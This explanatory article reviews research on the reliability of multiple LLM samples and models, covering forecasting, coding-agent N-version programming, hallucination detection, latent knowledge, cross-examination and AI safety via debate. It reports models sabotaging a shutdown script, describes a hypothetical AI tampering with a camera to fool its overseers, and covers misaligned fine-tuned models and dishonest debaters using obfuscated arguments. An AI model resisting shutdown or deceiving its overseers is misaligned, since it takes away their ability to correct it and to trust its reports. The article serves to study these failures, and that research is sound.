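Forecasts don't necessarily improve with more models either. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for the probability of events on a prediction market. On 94 questions whose outcomes came after the models' training data ended, the average forecast had a Brier score of 0.313 (lower is better). A forecaster who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The models' forecasts were evidently too confident, and averaging did not correct this.

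Douven then trained a formula on 160 older questions to give each model its own weight, which improved the score to 0.241. The size of a model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48), but hardly at all with its accuracy. Douven concludes that the formula was combining different errors, not just picking out the best models. Another explanation is that it mostly made the forecasts more cautious. A formula that used only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's forecasts scored nearly as well, at 0.243. That formula can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%, so it avoids the heavy penalties for confident mistakes.

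### From 27 students to 48 coding agents

Software engineers had already run a large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and much of the work was geometry. Each student received 15 worked examples, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests.

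Knight and Leveson ran the accepted programs on a million more random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The students had also named similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern.

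Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification and had each of 23 models, run in five agent systems, write the program in three languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Each combination of model and language produced only one program, so the results describe different combinations rather than repeated samples from one model.

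On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of that expected number comes from one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times and so would often fail alongside others by chance. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, there were 419 joint failures, compared with only 5 expected if failures were independent.

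Most of the joint failures came from the same geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

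Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. They see this as strong evidence that voting among agent-written programs is useful in practice.

The drop in the average overstates how well voting worked against the shared mistake. The program with 10,469 failures contributed more than half of the average of 387, and the other 47 programs averaged 173. Any two sound programs can outvote an unusually bad one, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program.

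The groups that failed did so about 416 times on average, and never more than 419. These counts fit a single fault shared by about 18 of the 48 programs. In that case, the chance that a randomly picked program had the fault was 37.5%, and the chance that at least two programs in a random group of three had it was 31%. Three-way voting therefore gave only slight protection against the shared mistake. A vote of all 48 programs would have corrected it, because most of them didn't have the fault. Using only OpenAI's Codex would also have worked, since none of its accepted programs failed.

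### Same-model groups on 224 programming problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared repeated samples from one model with samples from a mix of models across many more problems. For each of 224 contest problems that were neither too easy nor too hard, they asked each of twelve models for five solutions per combination of five languages and three prompts. They discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest.

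A solution counted as reliable if it passed every remaining test for its problem. Single solutions were reliable 88% of the time, and groups of five 91%. Nogueira and colleagues divided this gain by the gain they would expect if the group's members failed independently. The ratio was 0.44, so independent failures would have raised reliability to roughly 95%.

| How the group was formed | Share of the expected gain, three solutions | Share of the expected gain, five solutions |
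|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

With three solutions, all twelve models achieved a larger share of the expected gain when combined with other models than with more copies of themselves. Even so, mixing did not beat the best model, GPT-OSS, which reached 98% by itself. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97%.

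The benchmark for independence is probably too demanding. It treats every test for a problem as equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee's model gives reason to avoid. The simulation also requires more than half the solutions to pass a test, although a plurality could be enough in practice. These choices affect all the shares, but they don't obviously explain why groups from one model did worse than mixed groups.

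Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty solutions and found that those failing different tests often failed for the same reason. On one problem about connected regions in a grid, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring where the values were. Counting the tests that two programs both fail can therefore understate how similar their reasoning is.

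### Different prompts for the same model

Giving one model several different prompts would be an easy way to get some of this variety without using weaker models. Nitarach tried this in the olympiad competition entry, where gpt-oss-120b attempted each of the 50 problems eight times. In the standard prompt, Nitarach asked the model to explore, plan and check its work, and in others to start with small cases, work backwards from the constraints, identify the type of problem first, or write code first.

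| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Standard for all eight | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five standard, one each of three others | 40 |
| Three standard, five others | 40 |
| Two each of four prompts | 38 |
| Small cases for all eight | 37 |
| Work backwards for all eight | 39 |
| Identify the type for all eight | 36 |
| Code first for all eight | 41, 38 and 34 (three runs) |

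Nitarach's scores don't support the conclusion that more varied prompts made the results worse. The three mixtures averaged 39.3, the same as the standard prompt. Nitarach ran each mixture only once, while runs with the standard prompt ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. A single run can be misleading. The code-first prompt scored 41 on its first run, which looked like an improvement, but 38 and 34 on the next two.

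The experiments could also have missed a useful gain. With this much variation, an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of one problem would require about 45 runs of each version. The experiments rule out a large benefit from these mixtures, but not a small benefit or a small loss.

At a lower temperature of 0.5, the even mixture of four prompts solved 36 problems and the standard prompt solved 38. Varied prompts should have had more room to help at this temperature, because attempts from a single prompt would be more alike. Each figure comes from one run, so this difference could be noise too.

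Changing the model had a much clearer effect. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, also with eight attempts per problem, solved 35, 28 and 30 problems in three runs, an average of 31. The larger model solved about eight more, a much bigger difference than that between any mixture of prompts and the standard prompt.

Nogueira and colleagues also found little benefit from varying the prompt on code, which raised the share of the expected gain by only 0.02 to 0.03. A different instruction may help more if it changes how the model gets its answer. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, having the same model write and run programs corrected some wrong votes that further reasoning did not. Nitarach's prompts were less able to change the method in this way because every attempt could already run Python.

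## What agreement among samples shows about what a model knows

If ten runs of a model give the same answer, the model may have learned the right answer or a wrong one. Its training may also have taught it to give that answer even though its internal calculations point to another. The ten answers look the same in all these cases.

Latent knowledge is information that a model holds internally but may not report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To predict that footage correctly, the system must represent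 the tampering in some form, even though the footage doesn't reveal it.

The developers could train the model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two ways of answering would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" reports what the model's own calculation implies about the diamond, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Only the direct translator would be right about tampering too subtle for people to notice. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage looks the same. Its runs would all report that the diamond is safe, so resampling would not expose it.

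### Guesses, misconceptions and unreported knowledge

A model asked the same question many times usually gives scattered answers if it is guessing, and the same wrong answer if it has learned a misconception. If it represents the truth but reports something else, the right answer will still appear in many samples when the wrong one is only slightly more likely, but not when training has firmly fixed the wrong reply.

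Asking a different question many times can reveal more. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to keep secrets, such as a particular word.

In the 2025 paper, the researchers tested whether the model had learned its secret word by asking it for hints about a word of its choice. A model that has learned the secret should keep choosing the same word. Agreement is informative here because a model without the secret would have thousands of words to choose from. The trained models did much better on tests of this kind than the original models, which scored at or near chance.

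A bias toward one answer can also keep a model from reporting what it represents. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that judged whether a conclusion followed from premises. It answered "yes" every time and was right exactly half the time. Its preference for "yes" over "no" tended to be stronger when the conclusion did follow, but was never weak enough for greedy decoding to produce a "no". Random sampling could in principle recover some of this information, since "no" should appear slightly more often for invalid conclusions, but it might take a great many samples.

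### Agreement as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a match between two samples should change our opinion. It multiplies the odds that the model knows the answer by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(match if known) / P(match if invented)

Suppose two samples match 95% of the time when the model knows the fact and 5% of the time when it invents an answer. A match then multiplies the odds that the model knows the fact by 0.95/0.05 = 19. If the two cases seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model knows the fact rises from 50% to 95%.

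Now suppose the alternative is a shared misconception that makes samples match 90% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises a probability from 50% to 51%.

In practice we have to consider both guessing and misconceptions at once. The table starts from a 60% chance that the model knows the answer, a 30% chance that it is guessing and a 10% chance that it has learned a misconception. Each further match comes from a new pair of samples.

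| Evidence | Knows the answer | Is guessing | Has a misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| One mismatch | 9% | 88% | 3% |
| One match | 84% | 2% | 13% |
| Two matches | 87% | 0.1% | 13% |
| Ten matches | 91% | 0% | 9% |

The first match almost rules out guessing, which was the main alternative to a misconception, so a misconception becomes more likely than before. Ten matches in a row reduce the chance of a misconception only to 9%. If the misconception were as stable as real knowledge, further matches would not help us distinguish the two.

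On a yes-or-no question, where two guesses match at least half the time, a match multiplies the odds by at most 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. It would then take five matches to provide as much evidence as one did in the first example.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

With free-text answers, a program first has to decide what counts as a match. "Paris" and "It's the French capital" are the same answer to a question about where someone was born, but a program that compares words would treat them as different. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a method that compares meanings. In its simplest form it has three steps:

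1. Draw several answers to the same question.
2. Use a model that recognises whether one sentence follows from another, and put two answers in the same group if each follows from the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, where p_k is the share of answers in group k.

If ten answers all mean "Paris", the entropy is 0. If five name one city, three name a second and two name a third, it is 1.03. If all ten name different cities, it is 2.30. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of different answers, which is 1, 2.8 and 10 in these three cases.

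Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, such as invented birthdays. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, semantic entropy detected errors better than confidence scores based on individual tokens. Declining to answer the questions with high entropy also raised accuracy on the rest.

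SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied a similar idea to longer texts. It samples several more responses to the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the first. If a biography gives a date of birth that none of the other samples repeats, the sentence containing that date gets a high error score. Graham and colleagues describe the method as treating disagreement as a symptom of hallucination.

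### Errors that every sample repeats

Neither method gets much signal when a model repeats the same error across samples. Tan and colleagues compared detectors on these self-consistent errors and on errors that varied between samples. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

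The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal state, the numbers the model computes while processing the text, to predict whether an answer is correct.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
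| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probes of this model and a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy had been the best detector that needed no training, but it did slightly worse than chance on self-consistent errors. Its AUROC on these errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two sets of questions.

This failure follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error, because 15 samples that all repeat the greedy answer have zero entropy, the lowest possible score. A right answer can at best tie that score, and if its samples vary at all, it looks more suspicious than the error. A detector using those same samples therefore could not score above 0.5. Two of the eight results were slightly higher, presumably because the detector drew fresh samples or grouped them differently. The lower scores of the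 other detectors are more informative, since their failure doesn't follow from the definition.

Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's internal state. They then took a weighted average of this probe's score and the score from a probe on the first model. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in all 16 of their main comparisons, by between 1.5 and 10 points out of 100. The second model helps because it often doesn't share the error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

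Much of that gain may come from using a more knowledgeable second model. When the answers came from Qwen2.5-7B and the second model was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave no weight to the smaller model's internal state. A second model with only 3 billion parameters still helped, but less.

A model's internal state may contain little more information about its own accuracy than another model's internal state does. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a given model would answer it correctly. In most comparisons, a probe of another model's internal state worked about as well as a probe of the model's own, partly because different models tend to succeed on the same questions. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, using the model's own internal state gave an advantage of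 about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics.

Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, also tried to correct for popular answers, but without a second model. The method divides the probability of each answer given the question by its probability after a lone question mark. Goel's example is the Dutch city where the government has its headquarters. Amsterdam is a likely answer to almost any question about Dutch cities, so its high probability here is weak evidence that it is correct, whereas The Hague is an unlikely answer in general, so even a moderate probability counts in its favour.

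Choosing the answer with the highest ratio improved accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The experiments used GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, which are far behind current models, and the method chose from a list of prepared answers. The method would not help with a misconception that the training text repeats specifically in answer to the question.

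### Right answers that never appear

A model may rank the right answer highly by an internal measure and still almost never write it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this gap with about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. They drew 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the right answer if it was missing.

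Researchers defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the proportion of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score. They based the external scores on the model's probability of writing the answer or of calling it true when asked, and took the internal score from a probe they had trained on other questions. On average, they found 40% more knowledge with the internal score than with the best external one. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

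One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This B58 is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%. When the researchers asked Gemma to judge the candidates, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though that answer appeared in none of the 1,000 samples. The share falls to 7.2% if we count only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. Some of these cases could be luck. A random ranking would put the right answer first a fifth of the time if a question had four different wrong answers, but only 1% of the time if it had 99. Luck is a less likely explanation for the average gap, which appeared for every model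 and every type of question.

The table shows what this means for someone who wants a correct answer. The figures are averages over the three models.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 21.2% |
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Plurality vote over 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Highest internal score among the samples | 23.7% |
| Highest internal score, with the right answer added | 32.0% |
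| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

A vote over 1,000 samples was less than one point better than a greedy answer. Choosing answers by the internal score did a little better, but it would have gained another eight points if the right answer had always been among the samples. The samples also contained many right answers that the probe did not identify, some of which were probably lucky guesses.

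Larger models show a similar gap between what they have learned and what they can recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared. They counted it as known if the model could also usually answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

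GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them. This gap is partly due to different standards, because a model had to pass only one of two tests for a fact to count as encoded, but all four for it to count as known. If it passed each test 95% of the time independently, 99.8% of facts would count as encoded and only 81% as known, even though the tests were equally hard. The reverse questions are better evidence that models fail to recall facts they have encoded. The models did worse on these than on direct questions, even though they recognised the answers equally well in multiple-choice form.

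Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly. Sampling more short answers would repeat the conditions under which recall failed, whereas reasoning gives the model a new context.

A model that gets a question wrong can sometimes answer it correctly when given just the first token of the right answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models that first token and let them continue. On English questions whose answers were at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made the results worse.

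The first token also reveals part of the answer, so a model that corrects its error could just be making a better-informed guess. The researchers compared the right opening with wrong openings that were equally likely and suggested the same type of answer. The models continued the right opening more confidently, which suggests that they had some knowledge of the full answer. But searching through possible first letters without using the right answer helped little, because the models still ranked their own wrong openings higher.

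### Consistency across related questions

A model with a misconception can give the same wrong answer every time a question is repeated, but that answer may still conflict with its answers to other questions. If a model answers that a bridge opened in 1932, but also that its architect attended the opening and died in 1920, at least one of those answers is false.

In 2022 Burns and colleagues used the simplest relation of this kind, between a statement and its negation, to look for truth inside a model without any labelled answers. They trained a probe to give each statement a probability based on the model's internal state. If the probe gives a statement probability p⁺ and its negation p⁻, its penalty is

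[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from achieving this by outputting 0.5 for everything.

The main objection, which Farquhar and colleagues raised in 2023, is that truth is only one of many things that fit this description. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about their paper, makes the same point. Suppose a text mentions a person who has an opinion on every statement. Let h be 1 if the person accepts a statement and 0 if they reject it. A probe that assigns probability h to the statement and 1 − h to its negation has zero penalty, however often the person is wrong. The method can therefore find the person's opinion instead of the truth if the internal state represents that opinion clearly.

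In 2025, Wen and colleagues used a broader form of consistency. Their method searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and in which each label is easy for the model to predict from the others. It then trains the model on those labels. On several tests, including TruthfulQA, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. It did not work for an arbitrary preference that was unlikely to be prominent in the model. This suggests that the method brings out a concept that is already prominent, which on the successful tests happened to be the correct one.

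A prominent account can be false. The human simulator in the vault example would pass a consistency test, because a person who believes the footage has a coherent view of what happened. A model that had learned a well-developed conspiracy theory would also pass. True statements may be more consistent with one another because they all describe the same world, but a false account that many people have written about can be consistent over a wide range of questions.

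Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading material to the prompt, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but switched to Jacob Palis when told that several other agents had given that name. Perfect agreement among samples from one prompt did not show how the model would answer when the prompt changed.

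To predict which answers would hold up, the researchers asked about an average of eight related facts for each original question. They multiplied the success rate on the original question by the geometric mean of the success rates on the related ones. If a model always gets the original right and has success rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.1 on three related questions, its score is the cube root of 0.08, or 0.43. If the model never gets one of the related questions right, its score is zero.

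The score predicted stability. When other agents gave misleading opinions, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on roughly the third of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on a group of the same size with the lowest. But the score counts correct answers, so calculating it requires knowing which answers are correct. It measures how stable a model's correct answers are, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether frequently repeated errors are just as stable.

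### When a coherent model disagrees with itself

Disagreement between runs isn't always a sign of missing knowledge either. Graham and colleagues identify two other causes, one of which is that different runs interpret an ambiguous question differently. In an experiment they cite, models sabotaged a shutdown script and so appeared to resist being shut down. Most of this behaviour disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

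The other is indifference. If a model has no preference between two options but has to choose one, small cues or random draws will determine its choice. Some researchers inferred preferences from how often models chose to save people from one country over people from another. When a later study added a neutral option to comparisons of this kind, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Graham and colleagues tried to rule out both causes with 175 short questions that had either high stakes or a clearly preferable answer. One asked whether it was fine to drive home after four beers, and another whether to keep the cash from a lost wallet. Models could answer in their own words, so a model that found a question unclear could say so in every run and still be consistent. The researchers drew 20 samples per question, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold positions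 from two different groups. They then calculated the entropy of the groups, as in semantic entropy, except that answers with different meanings could share a group if they were compatible.

The 16 mainstream models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average entropy of 0.06, equivalent to about 1.06 positions per question. Each model took the same position in all 20 samples on 71% to 94% of the questions. A model would average 0.06 if one of its 20 samples disagreed with the rest on 30% of questions and all 20 agreed on the others.

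Versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data, and that serve as test cases for misaligned AI, were much less consistent. One, trained to write insecure code, had an average entropy of 0.89, or about 2.4 positions per question. When asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. Another, trained on details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, often identified itself as Hitler. It was just as likely to mention Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?", which suggests the training made the topic more likely in general rather than giving the model a stable persona.

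The two least consistent models had also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on GSM8K, so general damage may explain part of their inconsistency. A third inconsistent model had lost 9 points, but the others had lost almost nothing. The researchers restored consistency in both models they tried to fix by mixing an equal proportion of ordinary examples into the training data.

In a smaller test, Graham and colleagues asked 20 questions with three wordings each, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. Each mainstream model's answers took the same position in all 60 samples on at least 17 of the questions. When the fine-tuned models' answers varied, most of the variation was between samples with the same wording, so the tips and threats were not the main cause.

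The high consistency of the mainstream models is weaker evidence about what they know or intend. Some of the 175 questions asked what a model would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control, or whether it had goals its developers did not intend. Developers train models to give particular answers to such questions, and a well-trained answer will recur whether or not it is true of the model. Repeated sampling can also miss rare answers, since a position that a model takes in 1% of its runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 samples.

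## Questioning one copy about another copy's answer

Detectives interview witnesses separately because a false story is hard to extend consistently. Suppose two suspects agree to say they had dinner together at a certain restaurant. If a detective asks each one alone where they sat, who paid and what they talked about, they have to make up details they never agreed on, and their versions will probably differ. Two people who really ate there can answer most of these questions from memory.

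A user can check one copy's answer by questioning other copies about it. Suppose a language model names a certain novelist as the winner of a minor literary prize in 1987. Asking the original question again may produce the same wrong name every time. Instead, the user can open two new conversations, state the claim in each, and ask which book won, who else was on the shortlist and where the ceremony took place. These questions test whether the model has learned anything else that supports the name.

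Suppose two copies match on 95% of such details if the model has learned them and on 20% if each copy invents them. If the details are independent, the copies will match on all three 86% of the time in the first case and less than 1% of the time in the second.

### What the comparison with witnesses assumes

The argument assumes that each copy makes up its details independently. With greedy decoding, two copies given the same prompt will usually invent the same shortlist, so a match shows nothing. Random sampling doesn't help much if the model has a strong default, such as comparing time to a river.

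The copies also need to answer without seeing each other's answers. If a user pastes one copy's shortlist into the other conversation and asks whether it is right, the second copy may just agree. A memory feature that carries notes from one conversation to the next can cause the same problem without the user noticing.

Finally, the truth has to be easier to reproduce than an invention, which isn't so for famous fiction. If someone claimed that Sherlock Holmes was a real detective, two copies asked about his address, his friend and his housekeeper would both give Baker Street, Dr Watson and Mrs Hudson. The opposite problem arises with obscure facts. A model may have learned who won the prize but not who was on the shortlist, in which case its copies will contradict each other even though the original claim is true. A contradiction proves that at least one detail is wrong, but the claim may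 still be right.

### A language model as the examiner

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, turned cross-examination into an automatic test for factual errors. It has four steps:

1. A model, the examinee, answers a question in the form of a claim.
2. An examiner, which can be the same model with a different prompt, reads the claim and writes questions to test it.
3. The examinee answers them one at a time. The examiner can then ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns.
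4. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee named Hymenaeus and described Hera as a goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. The examiner rejected the claim.

The examinee has its claim and its earlier answers in its context, which makes it easier to stay consistent. Questioning fresh copies without that context might reveal contradictions that this method misses.

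Cohen and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four tests of factual knowledge. They scored the methods by F1, the harmonic mean of the percentage of rejected claims that were false and the percentage of false claims that the examiner rejected. The table gives the results when GPT-3 examined its own claims. The last row, calculated from GPT-3's error rates, shows the score a program would get by rejecting every claim.

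| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking "Are you sure?" | 28.9 | 31.8 | 32.3 | 34.8 |
| Probability of the answer | 53.2 | 53.9 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| One examination | 74.1 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| Majority of three examinations | 79.3 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 76.4 |
| Rejecting every claim | 33.6 | 41.0 | 66.6 | 71.9 |

On LAMA, about 202 of every 1,000 claims were false. A majority vote over three examinations caught about 157 of them and wrongly rejected about 38 true claims. On PopQA, 56.1% of GPT-3's claims were false, so rejecting every claim would give nearly the same F1 score as a single examination. The examination was still more useful, because 75.5% of the claims it rejected were false, compared with 56.1% if every claim were rejected.

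Cohen and colleagues report that leaving out the follow-up questions lowered scores considerably, for example from 78.0 to 68.3 on Natural Questions. But the 78.0 came from a vote over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups also used a single examination, most of the drop came from losing the vote.

The researchers also read 96 examinations, half of them failures. When the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given another false answer about 80% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned many false facts that fit together. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners and added that three edges meet at each. Both statements are false, but they are consistent because they describe a cube. When the examiner rejected a true claim, the examinee had answered another question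 wrongly about 45% of the time, as one would expect if it had learned the fact but not the details around it.

These figures describe models from 2023, and no one appears to have published a repeat with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work, *Cross-Examiner* (2025), tested the quality of follow-up questions about a model's explanations. More than 55% of the usable questions from its two best methods, which combined a language model with rule-based processing, got the top score from at least two human raters. For the best method that used only a language model, the share was less than half.

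### Questioning a saved copy in a debate

Cross-examination can also help a person judge an argument that is too long to check in full. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue about a question in short statements, after which a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that judges could settle a dispute about one small point even when the whole question is too hard for them to judge.

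Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes tests of this idea with human debaters. One problem was that a dishonest debater could change the meaning of a term partway through. Suppose the question is whether a town has grown. The dishonest debater says the population rose from 40,000 in 2010 to 55,000 now, but the first figure counts only residents inside the town boundary, while the second includes the suburbs. In fact the population fell by either definition, from 40,000 to 38,000 inside the boundary and from 56,000 to 55,000 with the suburbs. If challenged, the debater can defend the current figure by saying that the suburbs are part of the town, and the 2010 figure by saying that the town ends at the boundary.

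Barnes and Christiano's solution is to save a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can question that copy later, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. Here the opponent would ask it, "Does the town include the suburbs?" If the copy says "Yes", the 2010 figure is wrong, and the opponent can attack that. If it says "No", the current figure is wrong. If the debater then gives the other definition in the main debate, the opponent can show the judge both answers.

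Unlike the separate interviews, this method can expose a false argument even when every copy gives the same answer, because a consistent answer commits the debater to one meaning. In theory, it also lets debate settle more kinds of questions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, ordinary debate lets a judge with little time settle any problem in the class PSPACE, roughly those that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

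### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the possible values of the smaller factor into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these last two claims is false but can't tell which, so it must pick a range at random. The debater then splits that range in two and makes the same claims about each half. After 20 rounds, the chance that the opponent has picked the range containing the factor every time is about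 one in a million.

Questioning saved copies of the debater doesn't help, because the copies all give the same answers and none of them could locate the factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate in practice, since a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. But they built similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs. Honest arguments can look similar, because they can also be long and depend on every step. In two honest arguments that they partly wrote out, each with around 30 steps, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step. If 30 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 74%.

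Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw, or if it fails only when many of its steps are wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one subclaim and labels its estimate too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a claim that a human can judge directly. In each round, the prover's reward grows with the error in the estimates, but only if the prover named the direction of the error correctly.

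Suppose the prover splits the claim that RSA-2048 is prime into ten subclaims, each covering a different range of possible factors, and one range contains the smaller factor. The estimator can determine that one of the subclaims is false but not which one, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is too low by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to at most 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from the false argument, although nobody has found the factor.

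An honest prover can always win under two assumptions. It must be able to answer every question that its argument raises, and the argument must be stable. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then

P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority survives unless at least a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%. The difference matters for training, which needs on the order of ρ^d debates of d rounds each before it gives a useful signal. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10.

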